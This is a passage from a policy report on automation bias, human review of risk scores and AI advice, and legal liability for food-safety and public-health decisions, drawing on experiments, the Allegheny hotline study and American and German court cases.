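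Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. The doctors given flawed advice put the correct diagnosis first in 76 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for the others. NEJM Clinician reports that using the model was optional and that about 70 percent of each group consulted it.

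The average probably understates the effect of an error, because half of the cases had none. If the planted errors didn't affect the doctors' work on the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points on each flawed one. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that these doctors would have done better alone.

This result applies best to officials who work from documents. An inspector reading a model's summary of a supplier's history is in much the same position as these doctors, who had about 12 minutes for each case and no patient to examine. It applies less to an inspector who can look inside an open container.

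### Selective trust

People may also follow advice more readily when it fits what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They followed it no more often when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert.

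The second experiment, with 904 people, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the adviser was human again made no significant difference. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place shortly after a childcare benefits scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The civil servants may have been unusually alert to this danger, so it is hard to know how they would behave at another time.

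The evidence for selective trust therefore comes from the second group, not the officials. Selective trust is still a plausible risk at a port, where an inspector might accept a high score for a supplier from a country she distrusts and question the same score for a supplier from a familiar one. An authority could check its records for this by comparing how often staff follow equal scores for suppliers from different countries.

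The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with professionals, described in Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier solved sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

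About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the two groups with AI advice which kind they had, and the screen showed how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but the professionals with AI earned no more than those without it.

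The professionals' reluctance to follow the advice didn't protect the applicants. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those advised by the fair AI showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women. So a low rate of agreement with a system is poor evidence that staff are filtering out its faults. The Commission's own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

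Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. In another hiring experiment, at the University of Washington, people largely mirrored a biased AI's choices, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The qualified candidates in that experiment had equal credentials, so participants may have had little else to base their choices on, whereas the European professionals could weigh education, income and an interview score.

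Choosing between job applicants differs greatly from choosing between containers, and a food inspector can usually learn from a laboratory result whether she was right. But in follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how their decisions had turned out, both of which a port authority could give its inspectors.

### When people improve on the software

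The broadest evidence comes from two reviews that pool many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review that AI agents carry out and update, covers generative AI. Both measure differences in units of standard deviations. If inspectors' test scores had a standard deviation of ten points, a difference of 0.64 would be 6.4 points.

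| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments | 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helps people, but people and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. The 2026 review bases this second comparison on 171 of its 1,955 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself. Its researchers also checked only small samples of the AI agents' work by hand, so the older review is more reliable, although the software it covers is less like today's.

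In the 2024 review, people working with AI did better than either people or the AI alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (+0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One set of experiments found both patterns with the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. When the task was identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent.

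For every 100 hotel reviews, people introduced four more errors than they corrected, but with birds they corrected 17 more than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software.

A little algebra shows why checking good software is difficult. In a yes-or-no decision, let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *h* the share of wrong ones that a reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of right ones that she overrides. She repairs *(1 − a) × h* of all cases and spoils *a × f*. She improves the accuracy only if

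*h / f > a / (1 − a)*.

If the software is right 73 percent of the time, the person checking it has to be 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one for her overrides to fix as many errors as they cause. At 90 percent she has to be nine times as likely, and at 99 percent, 99 times. As the software improves, it becomes harder for her to improve on its recommendations, even if her own judgement has not changed.

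These averages need some caution when applied to food safety, because accuracy counts a missed violation the same as a false alarm, even though a missed violation does more harm. Also, in many laboratory tasks the person sees the same case as the software and can't gather more information.

### Screeners who noticed wrong scores

The best evidence on the other side comes from real work at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Staff there decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate, and from August 2016 they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the system marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

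The county later discovered that the software had been reading some of a family's records as zero, so some scores were wrong. In an analysis of 11,802 cases, the researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

Staff investigated 66 percent of the cases that the system marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those it marked by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the others.

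Staff did pay some attention to the software. Before it arrived, they investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have counted as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent.

De-Arteaga and colleagues give several likely reasons for this success. The staff had listened to the call and could still open the county's records, which held the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. It is an open question whether staff hired later, who have never worked without a score, would do as well.

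The study is not an experiment, and a score counts as wrong in it if it differs from what the model would have produced with the right data. Staff who read the right data could notice such errors, but this doesn't show that they could correct the model when its data were sound. They also had trouble with overestimates. Except at the highest scores, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones.

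This study is the most relevant of these to food inspectors. Missing records are a common reason for an inaccurate score, and an inspector who can open the supplier's file may notice that last year's violations aren't in it. An authority that introduces a score should keep the original records easy to open so that inspectors can keep catching such errors. It should also have new inspectors practise for a while without a score.

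### Explanations and warnings

The most popular remedy is to show people how the software reached its answer, but the results are mixed. The 2024 review found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. In the 2026 review, however, people gained more from AI when it provided explanations.

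These findings may be compatible. If an explanation mainly makes people agree with the software, it will improve their average result when the software is usually right, but make them worse at catching its mistakes. The 2026 finding is also exploratory, because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

Explanations may work better for finding faults that affect the whole system. ZEW describes an experiment in which more participants could identify an algorithm's bias after they received a simple explanation of it. An inspector could use such an explanation to report that a model penalises new suppliers, even if it doesn't help her assess a particular container.

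Warning people about particular cases has a measured benefit. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings on 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All the physicians had AI training and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with errors planted in three. Half also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light showing how reliable the recommendation was likely to be. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

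The traffic light was based on the average rating of three other language models. It gave the doctors new information about which cases to doubt, so the gain doesn't show that they had become more vigilant in general. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure.

A food authority could copy the idea by scoring each shipment with several models and marking the shipments on which the models disagree. This would not have helped with a fault like Allegheny County's, because models given the same faulty records would probably agree on the wrong score.

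### Judging first, training and workload

Another remedy is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation. Green cites experiments in which this improved the results of people working with algorithms, though he doesn't give the size of the gain. Deciding first might also make people cling to their own answer. In the American restaurant pilot, inspectors ranked restaurants before they saw the software's choices, and then mostly visited their own choices. Deciding first seems most useful where staff accept nearly every recommendation, as with a long queue of routine files.

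Training helps less than agencies tend to hope. According to Green, it can reduce some aspects of automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and the bias has persisted even when people had explicit instructions to verify the system. In a recent trial, the 44 doctors in Pakistan still showed the bias after their course, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so the size of the course's effect is unknown. Training is still worthwhile for other reasons, such as teaching inspectors that a percentile isn't a probability.

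Both trials with doctors planted known errors to measure how people respond to them. A food authority could do the same with old files, so that no real shipment is affected. One inspector's result will be imprecise. If she catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent. For a team that catches 140 of 200, the range is about 63 to 76 percent, which is precise enough to compare this year with last. Neither trial tested whether regularly planting errors keeps people alert, so for now the method is better justified as a way to measure how well people catch errors than as a way to improve it.

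None of the experiments described here varied the number of cases per reviewer. The argument for smaller caseloads rests on earlier studies, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which found that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely too much on software. Those studies give good reason to expect some benefit from giving an inspector 30 files a day instead of 60, but they don't show whether the benefit is worth a second salary. A manager could find out by assigning the two workloads at random and planting the same errors in both.

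Accountability may also help. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), which draws on older experiments, people examine a decision more thoroughly when they expect to answer for it.

### Officials who can investigate

None of these experiments used food inspectors or epidemiologists. The restaurant pilot involved inspectors, but it compared rankings and did not plant any errors. These officials differ from most of the participants mainly because an inspector can take a sample or visit the premises, and an epidemiologist can telephone the patients.

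The earlier example of 1,000 lots shows how much this could matter. Of the 100 flagged lots, 30 were in violation. Releasing a compliant one saves the $4,000 hold, while releasing one in violation causes a net loss of $196,000 ($200,000 of harm less the saved hold). An inspector who releases some of the flagged lots therefore comes out ahead only if she is more than 21 times as likely to release a compliant lot as one in violation:

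*(30 × $196,000) / (70 × $4,000) = 21*.

An inspector would find it very hard to reach that ratio by reading a file. The child welfare staff declined mistaken "mandatory" marks only about 1.3 times as often as they declined such marks in general. A rapid test at the port could reach it. If the test detects 96 percent of violations and never gives a false alarm, every compliant lot passes but only 4 percent of violating lots do, a ratio of 25. If it detects only 80 percent, the ratio is five, and the inspector should hold an average flagged lot even after a clean result.

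New evidence also weakens Green's argument that checking a prediction is harder than making one, because an inspector with a reliable test result doesn't have to judge the model's reasoning.

However, officials can't test everything. An epidemiologist with 100 alarms and time for five phone calls has to choose the five from a screen, which puts her in nearly the same position as the people in the experiments. The same is true of an inspector deciding which flagged containers to open. The discouraging results therefore apply most strongly to this first choice, and much less to what officials decide once they have a sample or a patient's account.

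An authority could measure the difference with past shipments whose laboratory results it already has. It might give inspectors 40 old files and plant wrong scores in ten of them. Half the inspectors would decide from the screen alone, while the rest could ask for a limited number of test results or supplier records before deciding. If the second group caught many more of the planted errors, the authority would have good reason to pay for rapid tests and for time to make telephone calls. If it didn't, the inspectors were probably asking about the wrong files and would need help choosing which ones to investigate.

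## Who answers when a recommendation is followed or ignored

Even inspectors who have time to investigate will sometimes make the wrong decision. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences, and liability is the part of that duty that courts enforce with damages. The two can fall on different parties. If an inspector releases unsafe food, a supervisor may discipline the inspector, while the people who fall ill may sue the state or, more likely, the company that sold the food.

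The table applies this to the four outcomes of a recommendation. "State" here means the public body that pays when a court awards damages. National laws differ, so the entries are a rough guide.

| Outcome | Official | Agency | Vendor | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a correct recommendation | Explains the decision if the business appeals | Defends its threshold | Nothing to answer for | Nothing to pay |
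| Follows a wrong one | Explains what she checked | Explains its choice of model, threshold and caseload | May be liable if the software was defective | May owe damages if an official breached a duty |
| Overrides a wrong one | May still face discipline if a rule forbade it | Should find out why the model was wrong | May have to correct the software | Nothing to pay |
| Overrides a correct one | Explains why she departed from it | Explains what information and powers it gave her | Usually nothing to answer for | May owe damages, especially if a rule forbade the override |

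The agency has something to explain in every row, but the name on the decision is usually the official's.

### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After an accident involving automation, the nearest operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the system, which protects the system's reputation.

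One of her examples is an override that went wrong. In 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. The reactor partly melted down. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

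Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator, so they had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. Elish chose the accidents she discusses to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often operators take the blame for other people's decisions.

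An inspector could be blamed whether she overrides the software or follows it. Suppose she has six minutes for each file and sees only a risk score. If she releases a high-scoring lot that makes people ill, her managers can blame her for ignoring the software. If the lot had a low score, they can blame her for trusting it, because her signature was supposed to be the safeguard. A fair investigation would establish what she could see and change in those six minutes, and also what could be seen and changed by whoever set her caseload and whoever decided to hide the reasons for the score.

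### Blaming the algorithm

Managers can also do the opposite and blame the software for their own decisions. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used a formula to allocate its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. The list included only seven of its more than 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who often treated COVID-19 patients, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2020). About 100 residents and fellows protested. A hospital director told them, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work," according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020).

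Stanford's vaccine formula was a set of rules people had written. According to RTInsights' *Stanford’s Vaccine Mishap Blamed on Complex Algorithm*, one likely problem was that residents had no formal department, so the formula overlooked their exposure to the virus. A trial run would have revealed this. An expert quoted in PBS's *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* suggests that Stanford could have asked staff to enter their job, age and training level, then checked who would get the vaccine.

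The residents' leaders made a more serious charge in a letter that Michigan Public (2020) quotes. They wrote that they understood the error had been found on the Tuesday, and that someone had decided not to revise the plan before releasing it. If they were right, Stanford's main failure was that nobody overrode the formula, even though people had seen that its output was wrong and had time to change it.

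Stanford later dropped the formula and gave residents more doses, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*. A resident told the newspaper that residents and department chairs had no part in the original decision. Either group might have noticed within minutes that the formula had left out almost every resident.

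UNESCO's recommendation rules out this excuse. A food authority can make it harder to use by recording who approved each threshold and who has the power to suspend the model. When the software fails, those officials have to answer for it alongside the inspector.

### Choices and rules in American law

Courts had to decide who answers for public health judgements long before agencies used machine learning. In the United States, the result often depends on whether the official had a choice.

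In May 1979, two-month-old Kevan Berkovitz took a dose of oral polio vaccine and caught polio from it. The disease left him almost completely paralysed. His family settled with the manufacturer, then sued the federal government for licensing the vaccine and approving the lot his dose came from.

People can sue the US government for negligence, but not over a "discretionary function", a choice that the law leaves to an agency or its staff. Under the test the Supreme Court applied in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the government is immune only if the official had a choice and that choice was a matter of public policy, such as how to balance safety against limited staff. An official has no choice if a statute, regulation or policy specifically prescribes what to do.

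The law required the agency to receive certain test data before it licensed a vaccine, and the family claimed that it had issued the licence without them. Officials had no choice about requiring the data, so the exception didn't apply. The regulations did let FDA decide how to supervise the release of vaccine lots, which would normally protect its decisions. But the family claimed that FDA had adopted a policy of testing every lot and blocking any that failed, and had then knowingly released a lot that failed. If so, FDA's policy had left officials no choice about blocking that lot.

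The court was unanimous, but it decided only that the case could go ahead. To win damages, the family still had to prove its claims and show that a private person would have been liable in the same circumstances.

To explain the test, the Court discussed an earlier case in which aviation regulators made spot checks because they couldn't inspect every aircraft. The exception protected both the decision to rely on spot checks and the inspectors' choices about how far to trust each manufacturer. Choosing food shipments for inspection is very similar. If FDA's software clears a contaminated lot under rules that staff set to make the best use of limited inspectors, people who fall ill would probably struggle to win damages from the government.

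Suppose the agency requires inspectors to examine every lot that scores above 0.8. An inspector learns that a lot's high score is based on another company's records, so she releases the lot without examining it. If the food makes people ill, the government may have lost its immunity, because the rule gave her no choice. If she instead obeys the rule and examines this lot while a worse one goes through, the victims would have to challenge the rule itself, which is a protected policy decision. A mandatory rule therefore makes following the score legally safer than overriding it, even when the inspector has a good reason to override.

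The agency could add an exception that lets the inspector override the score for lots with wrong data, but her decision might still fail the second question. Whether a record belongs to the right company is a matter of fact, not public policy. The Court left a similar point open in *Berkovitz*. If officials had checked the vaccine and wrongly concluded that it met the standards, immunity would depend on whether the check involved policy or only science. An inspector who leaves a flagged container unopened because she has time to open only seven may therefore have more protection than one who opens it and misreads the laboratory report.

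If an inspector accepts an advisory score without looking at the file, the American exception makes it difficult to hold the government responsible, even though doing so seems natural when an official has a choice and never uses it. The exception covers officials who fail to exercise their discretion and even those who abuse it. Blind acceptance of an advisory score may therefore carry little legal risk in a US damages claim, though the inspector's agency can still discipline her for it.

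An older case about a lighthouse suggests one limit to this immunity. The government could choose whether to run the lighthouse, but once it did, it could be liable for failing to keep the light working. By analogy, a health department's choice to use outbreak software would be protected, but its failure to repair a data feed that had been broken for a month might not be.

Businesses that suffer from a mistaken warning have also struggled in American courts. In 2008 US authorities named tomatoes as the likely source of a *Salmonella* outbreak that sickened 1,442 people, but the real source was hot peppers from Mexico. Growers who had left tomatoes to rot in the fields claimed $40 million. A federal judge held that the government owes no compensation for sharing its best information at the time, according to Food Safety News' *German Court* (2015).

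### Mistaken warnings in Germany

In May 2011, during an *E. coli* outbreak that killed about 50 people, Hamburg's health senator announced that the city's laboratory had identified Spanish cucumbers as the source. The laboratory had found harmful *E. coli* on cucumbers, but not the strain that was making people ill. Investigators later traced the outbreak to fenugreek sprouts. By then, Spanish growers were losing perhaps $200 million a week, according to Food Safety News.

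Frunet, a cooperative in Málaga, sued the city of Hamburg for €2.3 million. In October 2015 a Hamburg court ruled that Frunet was owed compensation but left the amount to be decided later. They settled about six years after the outbreak. Hamburg paid Frunet and another Spanish company a mid-six-figure sum each, and Frunet bore most of the costs of the main proceedings. If Frunet received about €500,000, it recovered a little over a fifth of its claim.

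Outbreak software could lead officials into the same mistake. A model might correctly identify a contaminated product and many illnesses nearby, and an official might then announce that the product caused the illnesses. Before she names a company, she needs evidence of that link, such as a matching strain in the product and the patients.

The federal authorities were also wrong about cucumbers, but won in court. They had advised people, especially in northern Germany, not to eat raw tomatoes, cucumbers or lettuce, based on a study of patients in Hamburg. Two vegetable producers sued the government and BfR, the federal institute that assesses food risks. According to the institute, a Berlin court found the advice reasonable given how severe the illness was, partly because the authorities had explained what they didn't know. The producers withdrew their appeals in 2015. An official who acts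 on a model's estimate could likewise protect the public and herself by stating how uncertain the estimate is.

Some growers received money without having to prove that anyone was at fault. The EU provided €227 million for producers of cucumbers, tomatoes and other vegetables who had withdrawn their goods, according to The Local's *Spanish sue Hamburg for E.coli cucumber warning* (2011). Such a fund is useful when officials must act on a probability. In the earlier spinach example, an immediate warning could be right even with a 70 percent chance that the grower was innocent. Compensating that grower would be fairer than making one business bear the cost of protecting everyone else, and it wouldn't require finding that the official did anything wrong.

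A more recent German case shows how closely courts may examine what an official knew. In March 2016, inspectors found *Listeria* in smoked pork belly from Sieber, a Bavarian meat company, at 1,900 times the usual limit. In May, genetic analysis linked the bacteria to more than 75 illnesses since 2012. Sampling then found low levels of *Listeria* in five more of the company's products. The Bavarian consumer protection ministry warned people about all of Sieber's ham and sausage that evening, after a court had refused to stop it. The company was insolvent by September, and its administrator claimed about €10.7 million from Bavaria.

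Some of the sausages had been pasteurised in their packaging and posed no danger. An appeal court in Munich held that officials should have asked about such products before issuing the warning, and made Bavaria liable for two-thirds of the resulting loss. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, overturned that part of the decision in December 2024 and sent the case back to Munich. In *Urteil III ZR 24/23* (2024), the judges accept that officials must investigate before they harm someone's interests, but only as far as is reasonable in the time available. Inspectors had found no sign of the pasteurised products during their visits or in the company's safety plans. The company had not mentioned them either, despite its duty to cooperate.

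Under this ruling, an official doesn't have to consider what she could not see after a careful examination, so she is protected from being judged in hindsight only if she made one. An official who issued a warning solely because of a model's score, without opening a file that contained contrary evidence, would be in a much weaker position. Accepting a recommendation without checking it is therefore riskier for the state in Germany than it seems to be in the United States.

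The company's duty to speak up also depends on its knowing what officials are relying on. An importer can correct a wrong supplier record if the agency tells it which record raised the score. If the agency reveals only that the lot is "high risk", the agency has little basis to complain later that the importer kept quiet.

German law sometimes leaves officials no choice about whether to inform the public. They must do so if at least two independent samples give good reason to suspect that a food exceeds a legal limit, even if there is no specific danger to health, according to OLG München's *Begründeter Amtshaftungsanspruch wegen undifferenzierter Warnung vor dem Konsum von Schinken- und Wurstprodukten* (2023), the appeal court's ruling in the Sieber case. Officials still have to judge whether the suspicion is justified. If a legislature tied a similar duty to a software score, it would need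 to leave officials at least that much judgement, or they would have to publish warnings they knew were based on faulty data.

The claims in these cases were against public bodies, so the officials who issued the warnings did not have to pay the damages themselves. DLR's *Birkel 2.0* (2023), a commentary in a food trade journal, complains that decision-makers face no personal consequences even for very poor work. That objection is reasonable when an official ignores the evidence. But an official who risked a €10.7 million claim with each warning would wait for more proof, and people would go on eating the food in the meantime.

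### What the vendor owes

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue companies that sell software. It counts software as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for certain harm from a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

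Someone who falls ill because faulty software cleared contaminated food could in principle sue the software vendor under these rules. She would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused her illness. Courts can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and they can presume some of these facts when technical complexity makes them too difficult to prove. Suing the food's producer or importer would usually be simpler, since contaminated food can itself be a defective product.

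A model isn't defective just because it misses some violations. In the earlier example of 1,000 lots, the system missed 20 of 50 violations at one threshold and five at another. If the vendor explained this and the agency chose the first threshold, the agency is responsible for the extra 15 misses. A fault like the one in Allegheny County, where software read some families' records as zero, looks more like a defect, though the vendor might reply that the agency had supplied bad data.

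An agency doesn't become liable under the directive just by using someone else's software. If it builds a model or substantially changes one, it might count as the manufacturer, but the directive is aimed at commercial activity, and it is doubtful whether food control qualifies. An importing company that loses money on a needless hold can't claim under the directive, because only individuals can claim and purely financial losses are not covered. An agency should therefore agree in its contract who pays if a software error stops hundreds of compliant shipments.

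The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, in some cases by letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. It would probably have changed little for food inspectors, because its preamble excluded cases in which the system only gave advice and a person made the decision. Claims against a public agency still depend mostly on national law, so what a state has to pay for the same mistake can range from nothing to a large sum, depending on the country.

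### Who should have to give reasons

A common proposal is to require officials to justify every override in writing. A supervisor or court can then examine their reasons, but if only overrides need a justification, officials have a motive to follow the recommendation.

Suppose new evidence leads an inspector to put a flagged lot's probability of violation at 1 percent. Using the earlier values, releasing it saves a $4,000 hold and adds $2,000 of expected harm, so the public gains $2,000 on average. Writing the justification costs the agency perhaps $30 of her time. But the inspector receives none of the $2,000. She loses half an hour of her shift, and there is a 1 percent chance that she will have signed a release that makes people ill. If she holds the lot, she has no form to fill in and probably no questions to answer. Holding 100 such lots would cost the public about $197,000, after allowing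 for the time she saved.

A wrong release does far more harm than a needless hold, which is a good reason to make some overrides difficult. The paperwork should apply to high-risk releases, whatever the software recommended, and an inspector who wants to check an unflagged lot shouldn't have to write a lengthy justification first.

Another option is to record reasons for every decision, including those that follow the software. At one minute each, 60 files would take an hour of an eight-hour shift, and inspectors would soon type "agree with score" for 50 of them. A better form would ask for the most important fact apart from the score and accept "none" as an answer. If inspectors answered "none" in 80 percent of cases, managers would learn that most decisions rested on the software alone. They could then give inspectors more information or stop presenting an inspector's signature as an independent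 check.

The agency could also ask for full reasons in a random sample of cases. Suppose the inspector has a one in five chance of having to write a five-minute explanation after each decision, whether or not she followed the recommendation, so she can't avoid the work by agreeing with the software. With 60 files, that would also take about an hour, but it would produce about 12 explanations worth reading. Decisions that harm a business, such as rejecting its goods, would still need reasons every time so that the business can appeal.

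Someone then has to read the explanations. Suppose inspectors make 1,000 decisions in a month. They follow the software in 900 and are wrong in 45 of them, and override it in 100 and are wrong in ten. A supervisor who audits all 100 overrides finds ten mistakes, while one who audits 100 randomly chosen decisions to follow the software finds about five. She should sample both kinds, because auditing only overrides would miss all 45 mistakes made by following the software. She should also see each file as it was when the inspector decided, without knowing whether anyone later fell ill, which is close to how the German judges treated the Bavarian officials.

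None of this will make much difference if inspectors fear punishment for an honest mistake, so they also need the protection from reprisal described earlier. It should cover reasonable decisions to follow the software as well as reasonable decisions to override it. It shouldn't prevent victims from suing the state, and it shouldn't cover an inspector who took a bribe or never opened the file. Otherwise, it would remove a reason to be careful. The short written reason is evidence that the inspector looked at the file, and she is more likely to write an honest one if she expects it to protect her.
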